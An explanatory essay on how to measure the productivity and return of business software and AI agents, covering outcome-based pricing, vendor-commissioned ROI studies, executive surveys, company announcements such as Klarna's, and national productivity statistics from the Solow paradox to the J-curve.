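# Measuring what software adds to productivity when AI agents do the work

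## What it means to measure the value of software

Businesses buy software because they expect it to earn or save them more than it costs, but it has always been hard to tell whether it does. An accounting package or a customer database produces nothing that a company can sell. Employees use it to produce things, and a good year may be partly due to the software, the employees or a competitor's bad luck. Companies have recently begun to buy AI agents as well, which are AI systems that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks themselves. For example, an agent can handle a customer's complaint from the first message to the refund. Some people who build agents argue that this changes the measurement problem, because a company can count finished tasks, check them and pay for them one by one.

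### Taylor's argument

Bret Taylor has made that case in several interviews. He is co-founder and chief executive of Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for businesses such as ADT and SiriusXM. He also chairs the board of OpenAI and was once co-chief executive of Salesforce. In *How AI is Reinventing Software Business Models*, a conversation recorded by Sequoia Capital, he said the industry was going from "selling productivity enhancement to selling outcomes". He was discussing market size, and reasoned that software companies can earn only so much by making lawyers a little faster, whereas a finished antitrust review replaces very expensive labour.

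Bret Taylor's argument about measurement rests on his account of how companies used to buy software. In Vanta's podcast interview *Bret Taylor of Sierra* (2025), he described a steak dinner followed by a presentation on return on investment, in which the vendor promised to make everyone some percentage more productive. He called this "hand wavy" and admitted that his description was a stereotype. He told Sequoia Capital that the vendor more or less left after the sale, while outside contractors spent six months or a year installing the product. He called the vendor's distance from the work "an active disassociation with the outcomes". On the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026, he said that when a project went badly, the customer blamed the installers, the installers blamed the product, and so on.

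Sierra uses outcome-based pricing, charging a pre-agreed rate for each case its agent resolves alone and nothing for a case it passes to a person. The link between this pricing and measurement is clearest in *Bret Taylor* (2025), Lenny's Wisdom's third-party summary of Taylor's July 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast. According to the summary, Taylor argued that agents make productivity gains measurable because they do jobs by themselves, whereas earlier software helped people do them.

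Taylor has a stake in the answer. Sierra's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its running contracts, was about $165 million when he spoke to Cheeky Pint, and the company earns that money by persuading buyers that a resolved case is the right thing to pay for. Sequoia Capital told its audience that it was in business with him when it introduced him. When he criticizes older software, he is also criticizing his competitors' products. He did concede on Cheeky Pint that nobody yet has a good way to price every kind of agent by its outcome. His host, Stripe co-founder John Collison, had raised the example of a property website, where most visits don't lead to a house purchase but may still be useful.

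### Assisting tools and agents

The loudspeaker maker Sonos is a Sierra customer, and its agent handles enquiries such as why a speaker's light has begun to flash orange. Suppose a customer writes in with that question and the company has bought an assisting tool, meaning software that helps with a task a person remains responsible for completing. The tool finds the right page of the manual and drafts a reply. An employee reads the draft, corrects it, sends it and closes the case. The company's records now show one closed case under the employee's name, just as they would have five years earlier. The tool may have saved four minutes or none, and nobody knows which because nobody answered the same message without it.

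Now suppose the company has an agent. The agent asks which model the owner has, talks the owner through a restart, confirms that the light has stopped flashing and ends the conversation. The log contains one complete conversation with no handover to an employee, and the company can count it with others of that kind. In customer service, such a conversation is called a resolution, provided the contract counts it as solved without a human.

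Assisting tools also leave records of activity, such as logins, drafts accepted and tokens used (the fragments of text by which AI companies meter their computing). Taylor argues persuasively that activity is a poor measure of value. He told Cheeky Pint that a company relying on an agent for sales would not be happy if the agent used a hundredth of the tokens but sold a tenth as much. He also recalled an old Apple story about an engineer whose manager wanted a daily count of lines of code, and who reported a negative number after tidying up a program. Other vendors have tried to find a better measure than tokens. Salesforce counts "Agentic Work Units", which Bloomberg Intelligence's *Salesforce on Measuring Agentic Work Outcomes* (2026) describes as a way to track work performed. But work performed is still not a task outcome, which is the end state of a task, such as a speaker that plays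 music again.

An owner who loses patience and closes the chat window may look much the same in the log as one whose speaker now works. To tell them apart, a company has to ask the customers, read a sample of conversations or wait to see who writes in again. The time and money this takes is the verification cost, and any calculation of the agent's value should include it.

### Return, productivity and attribution

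Return on investment (ROI) is benefits minus costs, divided by costs, over a stated period. A company that spends $100,000 on software in a year and gains $150,000 from it has a return of 50 per cent. Most of the costs appear on its invoices. The benefits are harder to measure, because a benefit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the software, which economists call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it, for instance from similar employees or customers who did not have the software.

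Attribution means deciding how much of an observed change the software caused. Taylor told Cheeky Pint that Sierra had raised the net promoter score of SoFi, a financial company, by 33 points. The score measures how likely customers say they are to recommend a firm. Crediting Sierra's agent with all 33 points would require knowing that nothing else SoFi did in those months pleased its customers. Taylor described the same difficulty in the Vanta interview when he said of founders who give advice, "You can't itemize that receipt", meaning that a founder whose company succeeded cannot tell which decisions were responsible.

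Economists who study whole industries mostly measure productivity rather than return, and they use two versions of it that can move quite differently. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A contact centre that closes 1,000 cases in 200 staff hours, for example, closes five an hour. If an AI agent takes over the 500 easier cases and the staff need 120 hours for the rest, the centre still closes 1,000 cases, so its labour productivity rises by two-thirds.

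Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs, both labour and capital. If the staff earn $30 an hour, the centre has saved $2,400 in wages. If the agent also costs $2,400, the centre gets the same output for the same total spending, and total factor productivity (treating the agent as hired capital) is unchanged. The agent's vendor could still truthfully advertise the two-thirds figure.

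### The net value of an agent's work

For a company deciding whether to keep an agent, the pieces fit together as follows:

**Net value = (completed tasks × share that would not have been completed anyway × value of each) − fees − checking − rework − set-up**

"Anyway" means without the agent and without spending anything in its place. The share therefore excludes speaker owners who would have found the answer on the support page or been helped by a salaried employee with time to spare. If the company would have had to pay someone extra to take the case, the case counts, and its value is the pay avoided. If nobody would have answered, its value is whatever a helped customer is worth to the company. Savings on staff count toward the sum only if the company actually spends less on staff or finds them something else worth doing.

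The net value of an agent depends heavily on the share of its cases that would otherwise have needed paid staff. Taylor guessed in the Vanta interview that a call to a phone company costs that company $10, perhaps $20. This example values each case that would have needed staff at $10, and its other figures are invented. An agent resolves 100,000 cases in a month at a fee of $1 each, or $100,000. Checking costs $50,000, rework on badly handled cases $60,000, and the month's portion of the set-up $40,000, so the total cost is $250,000. If 60 per cent of the cases would have needed staff, the benefit is $600,000, the net value is $350,000 and the return is 140 per cent. If the share is only 20 per cent, because most of the customers would have solved their problems themselves, the benefit is $200,000 and the company loses $50,000 a month. The company breaks even at 25 per cent, and the agent's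 log would be identical at all three percentages.

An agent's log can show the number of tasks marked complete and, together with the contract, the fees. Checking and rework show up in timesheets and reopened cases, if the company keeps those records. Some set-up spending appears on invoices, but set-up also includes training staff, redesigning processes and cleaning up data. Economists class spending on that work as intangible investment, and most of it never appears in the accounts as capital. No log records the share or the value, so someone has to estimate them. The old sales presentation was "hand wavy" about the same two quantities.

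The saving from each resolved case changes over time. Taylor told Sequoia Capital that buyers today compare an agent with the cost of labour but in ten years will compare it with other agents, which is why he called cost savings "a temporary drug". Once a rival agent can do the same job for 20 cents, a case resolved by the first vendor's agent saves the buyer 20 cents instead of $10, even though the number of resolved cases in the log is the same.

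### Task, job, firm and economy

A company can measure the value of software in a single task, a whole job or the firm's results, and economists can measure it across the economy. A gain at one level may not appear at the next.

Jobs contain many tasks. If enquiries about flashing lights take up a tenth of an employee's week, an agent that handles all of them frees only a tenth of the week. On Cheeky Pint, Taylor gave the example of an assistant who prepares the boss for meetings and fetches coffee, of which AI can do only the first. The work left over may also be harder than the work removed. In the contact centre above, the average case took 12 minutes before the centre introduced the agent, while the cases left to the staff take more than 14.

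Speeding up one job may not speed up the firm much, because the work also has to pass through other people. Taylor gave the example of a company taking on a new supplier. Lawyers draw up the contract, the procurement team negotiates, and the IT department enters the supplier into its systems. If this takes 17 days, Taylor's hypothetical figure, and the lawyers account for two of them, an AI tool that doubles the lawyers' speed cuts the total to 16. If the IT department can enter only ten suppliers a month, IT is the bottleneck, and the company cannot add an eleventh however fast the other stages become.

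Taylor concludes that the natural unit of AI productivity is "a process, not a person", and he bet that a company could cut the 17 days to one by putting someone in charge of the whole sequence. That is a guess, and he sells agents for processes. If he is right, though, timing the lawyers can also understate the gain, because much of the 17 days is presumably waiting that a firm could remove.

A firm's gain may not be a gain for the economy. Taylor expects cheap customer service to shift market share, but when one security company's agent wins a sale from another security company, the winner's revenue rises and national output grows little. Conversely, a firm that passes all its savings on in lower prices makes no extra profit, but its customers are better off.

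The size of the industry also matters. If an industry that produces 5 per cent of national output becomes 20 per cent more productive, the economy gains roughly 1 per cent. Taylor told Vanta that he had tempered his expectations after hearing the economist Tyler Cowen on this subject. As Taylor relayed it, Cowen's view is that software firms can absorb almost unlimited intelligence, but a new therapy still has to go through a clinical trial. Taylor later gave the example of a flower shop, where someone would still have to trim the stems even with a superintelligent assistant.

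Adding up the logs of individual firms can also mislead because two firms may count the same work. Sierra's agents work for health insurers and for the hospitals and clinics that phone insurers to get paid, and Taylor told Cheeky Pint that agents have already dealt with each other in English over ordinary phone lines. Each side can log a completed task for such a call, but only one bill is settled, the same as when two clerks handled the call. The economy's gain depends on what those clerks do now.

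## Vendor studies, buyer surveys and company announcements

Most published figures on the return from business software come from its vendors, surveys of its buyers, or announcements by companies that use it. A vendor that wants a figure from an outside source can pay a research firm to produce one. Forrester, an American research and consulting company, sells such studies under the name Total Economic Impact. Vendors of AI agents now buy them, as server vendors did before.

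### How Forrester builds a commissioned study

Forrester (2022) describes its method in a study of its own product, *The Value Of Building An Economic Business Case With Forrester*. Its consultants interview the vendor's staff and Forrester's analysts. They then interview some of the vendor's customers, merge the answers into an imaginary "composite organization" and build a financial model of it. The process takes 14 to 16 weeks.

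Salesforce commissioned a Forrester study of Agentforce, its platform for building AI agents. For *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Agentforce For Customer Service* (2025), Forrester interviewed six managers, whose employers ranged from a healthcare company with 10 to 20 employees to an education company with 17,000. Forrester used the interviews to model a composite company that has 50 customer service representatives and receives 500,000 cases in its first year with Agentforce.

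Forrester assumed that the agent would resolve a quarter of those cases alone, and that each would have taken a representative eight minutes. For every other case, it assumed the agent would save the representative six minutes, four by collecting the customer's details before the handover and two by writing up the case afterwards. A representative costs $23 an hour, including overheads.

| First-year benefit | Calculation | Amount |
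|---|---|---|
| Cases the agent resolves alone | 125,000 cases × 8 minutes at $23 an hour | $383,333 |
| Help with the remaining cases | 375,000 cases × 6 minutes at $23 an hour | $862,500 |
| Total | | $1,245,833 |
| Total after a 15% deduction for risk | | $1,058,958 |

In the model, the agent's share of cases rises to 35 per cent by the third year, and the number of cases grows by 5 per cent a year. Forrester discounted future amounts by 10 per cent a year, because money that arrives later is worth less today. After discounting, the three-year benefit is $2.8 million. The costs are $564,000, of which $430,000 pays for Agentforce and $134,000 for the composite's own labour. The net present value (benefits minus costs) is $2.2 million, and the ROI is 396 per cent.

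Nearly two-thirds of the three-year saving comes from cases that a person still finishes, with Agentforce's help. Counting only the cases that Agentforce resolves alone would give a return of about 80 per cent on the same costs.

### Selection, missing controls and the sponsor's interest

The vendor chooses which customers Forrester interviews. According to Forrester, the vendor's marketing staff find and vet the customers, introduce them to the consultants and comment on the interview guide. In an older Forrester study of server equipment, *The Total Economic Impact of Dell FX Architecture*, a disclosure states that Dell supplied the customers' names but did not take part in the interviews. A vendor is unlikely to suggest a company that gave up on the product after three months, and the managers it does suggest may well have chosen the product themselves.

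Forrester also has no comparison group of similar companies without Agentforce, so its estimate of what would have happened without the product depends on what the managers remember or assume. One of the six managers, at a professional services company, told Forrester that the company's old chatbot had resolved under 10 per cent of enquiries and that Agentforce resolved over 30 per cent, a gain of roughly 20 percentage points. In its model of the composite company, Forrester subtracts nothing for what an old chatbot would have resolved and attributes the full 25 per cent to Agentforce.

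The assumption that Agentforce halves handling time also rests on interviews. The managers gave reasons why handling had become quicker, such as customers having their details ready. Beside the assumption, Forrester quotes only one before-and-after timing of staff work, from a technology company that had cut the time spent on notes after a call by 30 per cent from 5.5 minutes.

Forrester then values every saved minute at the full wage. At 2,000 paid hours a year, the first-year benefit after the risk deduction equals the pay of 23 of the composite's 50 representatives, although the calculation does not remove 23 people from the payroll. Forrester mentions that the composite can grow without hiring, but with cases rising 5 per cent a year, that avoids only two or three hires a year.

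Forrester valued saved time more cautiously in a study for Microsoft, *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Microsoft's Agentic AI Solutions* (2026). It halved the value of the time that new employees saved while learning their jobs, because not all of that time becomes useful work. It valued another labour saving by counting the vacancies that the composite organisation could leave unfilled, which came to 158 of nearly 5,000 over three years. Forrester calculated an ROI of 120 per cent. Halving all the benefits in the Agentforce study would cut its ROI from 396 per cent to about 148 per cent.

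The Microsoft study has a different weakness. Two-thirds of its benefits arrive in the third year, and Forrester itself wrote that "it is still early days for agentic AI", so much of the 120 per cent return is a forecast. Forrester (2025) had estimated a 116 per cent return for Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A buyer can't rank the three products by these returns, because each comes from a separate model with its own assumptions.

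Sponsors buy Forrester's studies to help sell their software, though Forrester keeps editorial control and refuses changes that contradict its findings. One marketing executive told Forrester that sales staff had been getting stuck on price and "needed more ammunition". Forrester interviewed eight clients that had bought its studies and calculated that buying one brings a return of 134 per cent, largely through extra sales. One client said its study had influenced 233 potential sales worth $19 million, although nobody knows how many of those buyers would have come anyway.

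Forrester's deduction for risk doesn't correct these problems. It allows for results that vary with the number and difficulty of cases, staff training and wages, but it doesn't estimate what would have happened without the agent. A 15 per cent deduction also changes little in the Agentforce study, because the benefits would have to fall by 80 per cent before the return reached zero.

### A worked example

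Suppose a company buys an AI assistant for 1,000 staff at $30 a month each, or $360,000 a year. The staff say it saves them 30 minutes a day. They work 230 days a year and cost $50 an hour. The table begins with the calculation a vendor might present and then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Benefit | Cost | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes saved a day, all of it turned into output | $5,750,000 | $360,000 | 1,497% |
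| 10 minutes saved, all of it turned into output | $1,916,667 | $360,000 | 432% |
| 10 minutes saved, half of it turned into output | $958,333 | $360,000 | 166% |
| The same, with $600,000 of set-up cost | $958,333 | $960,000 | −0.2% |

The return falls from almost 1,500 per cent to about zero, although the product, price and number of users are the same in every row. Saving each employee less than two minutes a day would cover the cost of the licences alone, if all of that time became output. Almost any survey of satisfied users will therefore produce a high return if the company leaves out set-up costs and assumes that employees spend every saved minute working.

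If the company spreads the set-up cost over three years, the first-year return in the last row becomes 71 per cent. Spreading the cost this way is reasonable only if the staff will use the assistant for all three years.

To estimate the minutes saved and the share of them that becomes output, many companies simply ask people.

### What buyers and workers report

McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, runs one of the most widely quoted surveys. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,719 people in 97 countries, surveyed online in May and June 2026. Eighty per cent said AI improved their own productivity, but only 37 per cent attributed any of their organization's EBIT (earnings before interest and tax) to it. That share was essentially unchanged from 2025, although more companies were using AI widely.

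McKinsey asked about personal productivity only among people who use AI in their jobs. It asked them which of several statements described their experience, including "Improves my productivity." Someone who saves two minutes a day and someone who saves two hours could both choose that statement. The respondents were also more senior than typical employees. Of the roughly 1,490 who answered, 654 held top executive posts, another 424 were executives or senior managers, and only 195 had no managerial role.

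A respondent to the profit question has to know the organization's profit and judge how much of it AI caused. A company could gain from AI without the respondent knowing, and an enthusiastic executive could credit AI with profit that came from higher prices. Tinkoff and colleagues describe the difference between 80 and 37 per cent as a gap between individual gains and enterprise impact. The two percentages count people who said yes to different questions, and neither measures the size of a gain. Their interpretation may still be right, and it would fit the example above, in which time saved never becomes output.

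EY, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 100 chief executives in the United Kingdom. *Half of UK CEOs rank AI as a top productivity driver* (Shrini, 2026) reports that half of them placed AI tools among their top three sources of productivity gains over the past year. The ranking doesn't show whether those gains were large. Even if EY chose the respondents at random, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points in either direction.

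Shrini also reports that only 14 per cent of the British executives had full, real-time visibility of what AI costs them, and that 32 per cent saw significant gaps in their ability to judge the return. In EY's worldwide survey of 1,200 chief executives, 16 per cent chose an answer that combined detailed, real-time visibility of costs with high confidence in the return (Neely, 2026, *EY-Parthenon CEO Outlook*). A chief executive who could see every cost but doubted the return couldn't honestly choose that answer. If EY used the same option in Britain, the 14 per cent may leave out some executives who know their costs.

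Surveys tend to get less positive answers when they ask about money than when they ask about productivity. In PwC's *29th CEO Survey*, 21 per cent of chief executives said AI had increased revenue in the past 12 months, and 60 per cent reported little or no change in costs. Economists have found even smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, and nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over three years.

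### Speed and value in METR's survey

Surveys of this kind leave respondents to decide what productivity means. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to be more exact when it surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked how much faster AI made their tasks, and separately how much more valuable it made their work. The questions about value included how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement, and how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to match the value of last month's work.

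The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected a difference, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that matters little to the project. If the dashboard takes one hour instead of ten, multiplying the time saved by the researcher's wage gives a benefit of nine hours' pay, even though nobody would have spent ten hours building it by hand.

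METR doubts that even the lower figures are accurate. Its own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of its earlier experiment. In that experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

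The sample was also far from random. METR recruited people through the programming site GitHub, university directories, social media and its staff's own contacts, and only about 2 per cent of those it emailed took part. METR designed two of its questions about value to produce equivalent answers, but they didn't. It discarded only 10 of 359 responses for poor quality, although about two-thirds of respondents triggered at least one of its warnings about inconsistent or impossible answers.

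The survey is still useful because it shows how much the answers depend on the question. Employees may answer "three times" to a question about speed when they would have answered "one and a half" to one about value, and most companies ask about speed or don't specify.

### The claim that 95 per cent of pilots returned nothing

Surveys can also mislead by being too pessimistic. In August 2025 news outlets reported that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots had produced no return. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a July report by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, an MIT project on networks of AI agents. They interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. None of these is a random sample of companies or pilots.

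The 95 per cent figure refers to AI tools that companies build or buy for a specific task. About 60 per cent of organizations had looked into such tools, 20 per cent had reached a pilot and 5 per cent had put one into successful use. The remaining 95 per cent includes 80 per cent that never ran a pilot and 15 per cent whose pilot did not lead to successful use. A quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. More organizations, about 40 per cent, had put general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT into use.

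Challapally and colleagues counted a tool as successful if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. By that standard, a tool that saved time in a department where nobody kept track was a failure, and one could count as a success because its users believed it had helped. They cautioned that their figures came from individual interviews rather than official company reporting. They also had a stake in the subject, since NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents and the paper recommended tools that remember and learn. The paper's evidence fits the view that many companies had not yet measured a gain by mid-2025, but it does not show that the return was zero.

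### Announcements by Klarna, Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

Companies that use agents sometimes publish figures much more specific than survey results. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in a month, or two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents, that customers were finishing in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and that they were as satisfied as with human staff.

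In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept using its AI assistant, though some commentators took this to mean that the assistant had failed. According to *AI Agent ROI in Customer Service 2026*, an article by the software vendor Solvraone, Klarna's annual filing for 2025 puts the assistant's share of chats at 80 per cent.

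The 11-minute baseline in the 2024 figures can mislead. If 700 people each work 160 hours a month, they have just under three minutes for each of 2.3 million chats. The two figures can both be true if employees handle several chats at once, and one manager in Forrester's Agentforce study mentioned staff handling five. The 11 minutes would then be the customer's time rather than the employee's, and multiplying the nine minutes saved by an hourly wage would overstate the labour saving several times over.

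The comparison of customer satisfaction has a similar problem. An assistant that passes difficult cases to people keeps the easy ones, and customers with easy cases are probably happier whoever answers. The assistant could therefore score as well as Klarna's employees even if it gave worse service on the same kind of question. To find out, Klarna would have had to compare the two on similar enquiries, ideally by assigning customers to one or the other at random.

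Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people now that it used agents. The company then explained that it had stopped replacing support engineers who left and had moved hundreds of employees into other work, including sales. Salesforce still had to pay the employees it moved, so it didn't save 4,000 salaries, and the benefit depends partly on what those employees now sell.

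Benioff compared Salesforce's support staff with the 9,000 it used to have, but the relevant baseline is the number it would have had without agents. That number could be higher than 9,000 if Salesforce's customer base was growing, or lower if it would have cut support anyway. Salesforce sells the agents, so the announcement was also advertising.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot that, by its account, had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. In August the bank apologized, said it had been wrong to treat the jobs as redundant, and let the employees keep them.

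The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. If the bot took 2,000 calls a week while other causes added 3,000, the bot would have worked, but staff would still have had 1,000 more calls a week to answer than before. The number of staff the bank needs depends on how many calls are left for them to answer.

The bank's own figure, a reduction of 2,000 calls a week, also looks too small to justify cutting 45 full-time jobs by itself. At eight minutes each, the time in Forrester's composite, those calls would take about 267 hours, or seven people's work in a 38-hour week. Each call would have had to take over 50 minutes of staff time to account for all 45 jobs. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts.

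Executives often expect AI to remove more jobs than it does. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 32 per cent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year. In 2026 only 14 per cent said it had, yet 39 per cent expected a reduction in the coming year. Announcements of planned cuts are also forecasts, and they become evidence about productivity only once the work has continued without those employees.

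### Whether renewals prove the value

Vendors can reasonably reply to much of this that their customers spend their own money, employ finance departments to question the spending, and can leave when the contract ends. They can argue that these customers wouldn't renew if the software were worthless, whatever a consultant's model predicted. Renewal is better evidence than an interview in one respect, because a buyer who misjudges the software loses money.

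Buyers do react to costs, and they turn some products down. About a fifth of the respondents to McKinsey's survey said operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI, and 32 per cent said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the function itself with AI coding tools.

Many buyers, though, track what they spend on software more carefully than what they gain from it. CFOtech UK's *Most firms fail to measure real financial returns on AI* (2026) covers a survey of 60 senior data and AI leaders by the consultancy Cynozure, which found that only 15 per cent of organizations put a monetary figure on the effect of their data and AI work. *Two-in-five businesses expect major AI benefits but lag on ROI metrics*, an article on research by another consultancy, Wavestone, gives a milder result, with 46 per cent of organizations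 having no structured way of measuring the return. Most of those relied on informal judgements by experts. Consultancies have an interest in finding that companies need help, and 60 leaders is a small sample. But if these surveys are even roughly right, many organizations renew their software without calculating its return.

McKinsey's results also suggest that companies spend on AI for reasons other than measured profit. Sixty per cent of respondents expected their organizations to increase investment in AI over the next year, but only 37 per cent could attribute any profit to it. Michael Chui, one of the survey's authors, says companies increasingly manage chatbots as "a necessary cost of doing business", much like office software. Companies can renew such software for years without calculating its return.

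A renewal also can't confirm a vendor's study if the study persuaded the customer to renew. One client told Forrester in 2022 that its own sales team shows the Forrester study to customers whose contracts are about to expire, to point out the benefits that others have had.

A buyer can be right to renew a product that has so far produced no net gain. In the last row of the worked example, the company spent $600,000 on set-up and broke even in its first year. It can't recover the set-up money by cancelling, so for the second year it compares only $360,000 of licences with $958,333 of benefits, and renewing is clearly right. The renewal shows that the company expects the assistant to be worth more than next year's fee, but not that the whole investment has paid off.

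METR asked survey respondents to put a value on losing AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29 per cent of salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers rather than employees receive most of the value of the work. It suggests that future surveys actually remove some people's access for a month, and also ask employers what the loss would cost them. A company with a renewal approaching could learn more by withdrawing the software from randomly chosen teams and comparing their output with that of the teams that kept it.

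## National statistics on computers and productivity

For a long time, national statistics did not show the productivity gains that vendors of business software claimed. Those statistics cover every buyer, satisfied or not, so gains that large should eventually have appeared in them. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a puzzle economists now call the Solow paradox.

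The University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson gives the growth rates behind the remark. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, divides the years since the Second World War into four periods:

| Period | Average growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% a year |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% a year |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% a year |
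| 2005–2015 | 1.3% a year |

Output per hour doubles in 26 years if it grows at 2.7 per cent a year, and in 47 years if it grows at 1.5 per cent. The slowdown had already lasted more than a decade when Solow wrote, and companies had been buying computers throughout that time.

The figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and cover private nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of national output. The Bureau leaves out government because statisticians measure most government output by its cost. If a tax office processed twice as many returns with the same staff and budget, its recorded output would hardly change.

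### Growth accounting

Labour productivity can rise because workers have more equipment or because they get more out of the equipment they have. Growth accounting, a method Solow set out in the 1950s, separates the two. It weights the growth of each input by that input's share of national income and subtracts the result from the growth of output:

**Residual = output growth − (labour's share × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital)**

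The residual is the growth of total factor productivity. Suppose output grows by 4 per cent in a year, hours by 1 per cent and capital by 5 per cent, and that workers receive 70 per cent of income and owners of capital 30 per cent. Labour accounts for 0.7 percentage points of the growth and capital for 1.5, which leaves a residual of 1.8. Output per hour grows by 3 per cent, of which 1.8 points are the residual and 1.2 come from capital deepening, the increase in capital per hour worked.

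Income shares serve as weights because a firm in a competitive market pays roughly what an input adds to output. The residual also includes everything the economist failed to measure, which is why Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956.

To measure the contribution of information technology, economists separate computers, software and communications equipment from other capital. If this capital earns 5 per cent of national income and the amount of it per hour worked grows by 20 per cent a year, it adds one percentage point to annual labour productivity growth. The industries that make the technology can also contribute by raising the residual, for example when a factory produces faster chips with the same staff and machines.

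Labour productivity growth in the United States rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, attributed about two-thirds of that increase to the use of information technology and the production of computers. In *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (2008), Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh estimated that growth rose from 1.5 per cent a year in 1973–1995 to 2.7 per cent in 1995–2000. They attributed 0.6 points of the increase to more information technology capital per hour worked and 0.3 points to faster progress in producing the technology.

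These results seemed to settle the Solow paradox, but they are of limited use to a buyer of software because growth accounting does not measure what a computer does for its owner. It rests on the assumption that computers earn a normal return, as other capital does. If thousands of companies installed a program that nobody used, the calculation would still attribute some growth to the program, and the residual would be lower by the same amount.

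The boom ended before the financial crisis, with productivity growth falling by more than half after 2004. Syverson cites several studies that trace the slowdown to fading gains from making and using information technology. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, US output in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person.

### Where the gains might have gone

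Some economists suspected that statisticians had missed productivity growth from computers. Statisticians usually estimate output by adding up what buyers spent and dividing by a price index. If a $100 program becomes twice as useful and still costs $100, the index should fall by half, but statisticians who overlook the improvement record no growth. Free products such as web search barely enter the figures.

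Syverson tested in four ways whether unmeasured digital products had caused the apparent productivity slowdown. One test compared 30 countries, since the slowdown should have been worse in those that make or use more digital technology. Productivity growth slowed in every country except Spain, but the size of the slowdown was unrelated to the share of households with broadband or to technology industries' share of the economy.

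Syverson also gathered estimates of what the internet is worth to American consumers beyond what they pay for it. Most were less than $150 billion a year. The largest, based on valuing every hour of leisure at the average after-tax wage, implied a gain of $842 billion since 2004, which is less than a third of the missing $2.7 trillion.

Syverson calculated that the real output of the industries that make and run digital technology would have had to grow by six times the recorded amount for mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown. The last test compared national income with national product, which should in principle be equal. If companies were paying people to make things that they then gave away, income would exceed product. Income did exceed product after 2004, by an average of 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, but the gap had opened in 1998, in the middle of the boom, and the extra income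 was going to profits, not wages.

Syverson considered none of these tests decisive alone, but together they make it hard to blame most of the slowdown on bad measurement. They do not show that the statistics capture the full value of software. Statisticians could miss a great deal of value every year without creating an apparent slowdown if they missed about as much before 2004 as after.

Some of the gains may also have only moved business from one company to another. Suppose two insurers each spend $10 million on software that identifies the other's dissatisfied customers. Each could report a good return, since it would have lost business without the software, but together they sell no more policies than before. The national accounts would show more capital and no more insurance, which lowers the residual. Those accounts do not record whether a sale came at a rival's expense, so they cannot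 show how much software spending only shifts business between companies.

Another possibility is that the real effects were small. In the earlier example, information technology adds one percentage point to growth because it earns 5 per cent of income. If it earned 1 per cent, the same rapid growth would add only 0.2 points, too little to notice. This probably explains much of Solow's original puzzle, since computers were still a small part of the capital stock in 1987. Economists now have the same argument about AI. Daron Acemoglu expects much smaller gains than Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel do. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that they use the same formula with different assumptions.

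The productivity gains from computers may also have been delayed. Electricity took a generation to transform manufacturing because companies first had to rearrange their factories. Robert Gordon regards the productivity boom of 1995–2004 as a one-off. But Syverson notes that the gains from electricity and the combustion engine came in several waves, so a second wave from computing would not be surprising.

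### The productivity J-curve

Delayed returns from new technology create a separate measurement error. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018; final version 2021) starts from the intangible investment companies must make before a technology such as electricity or AI pays off. Studies of individual firms also find that computers pay off best when combined with this investment. Like building a warehouse, intangible investment creates something lasting, but it mostly goes unrecorded.

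Suppose a company with 100 workers makes $10 million of goods a year. It adopts new software, whose price is ignored here, and takes ten workers off production for two years to redesign its processes. In the third year, those workers return to production and the company starts using the new processes.

| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Measured productivity against the start | Corrected productivity against the start |
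|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10.0 million | – | – | – |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | −10% | 0% |
| 3 | $10.6 million | – | +6% | +2% |

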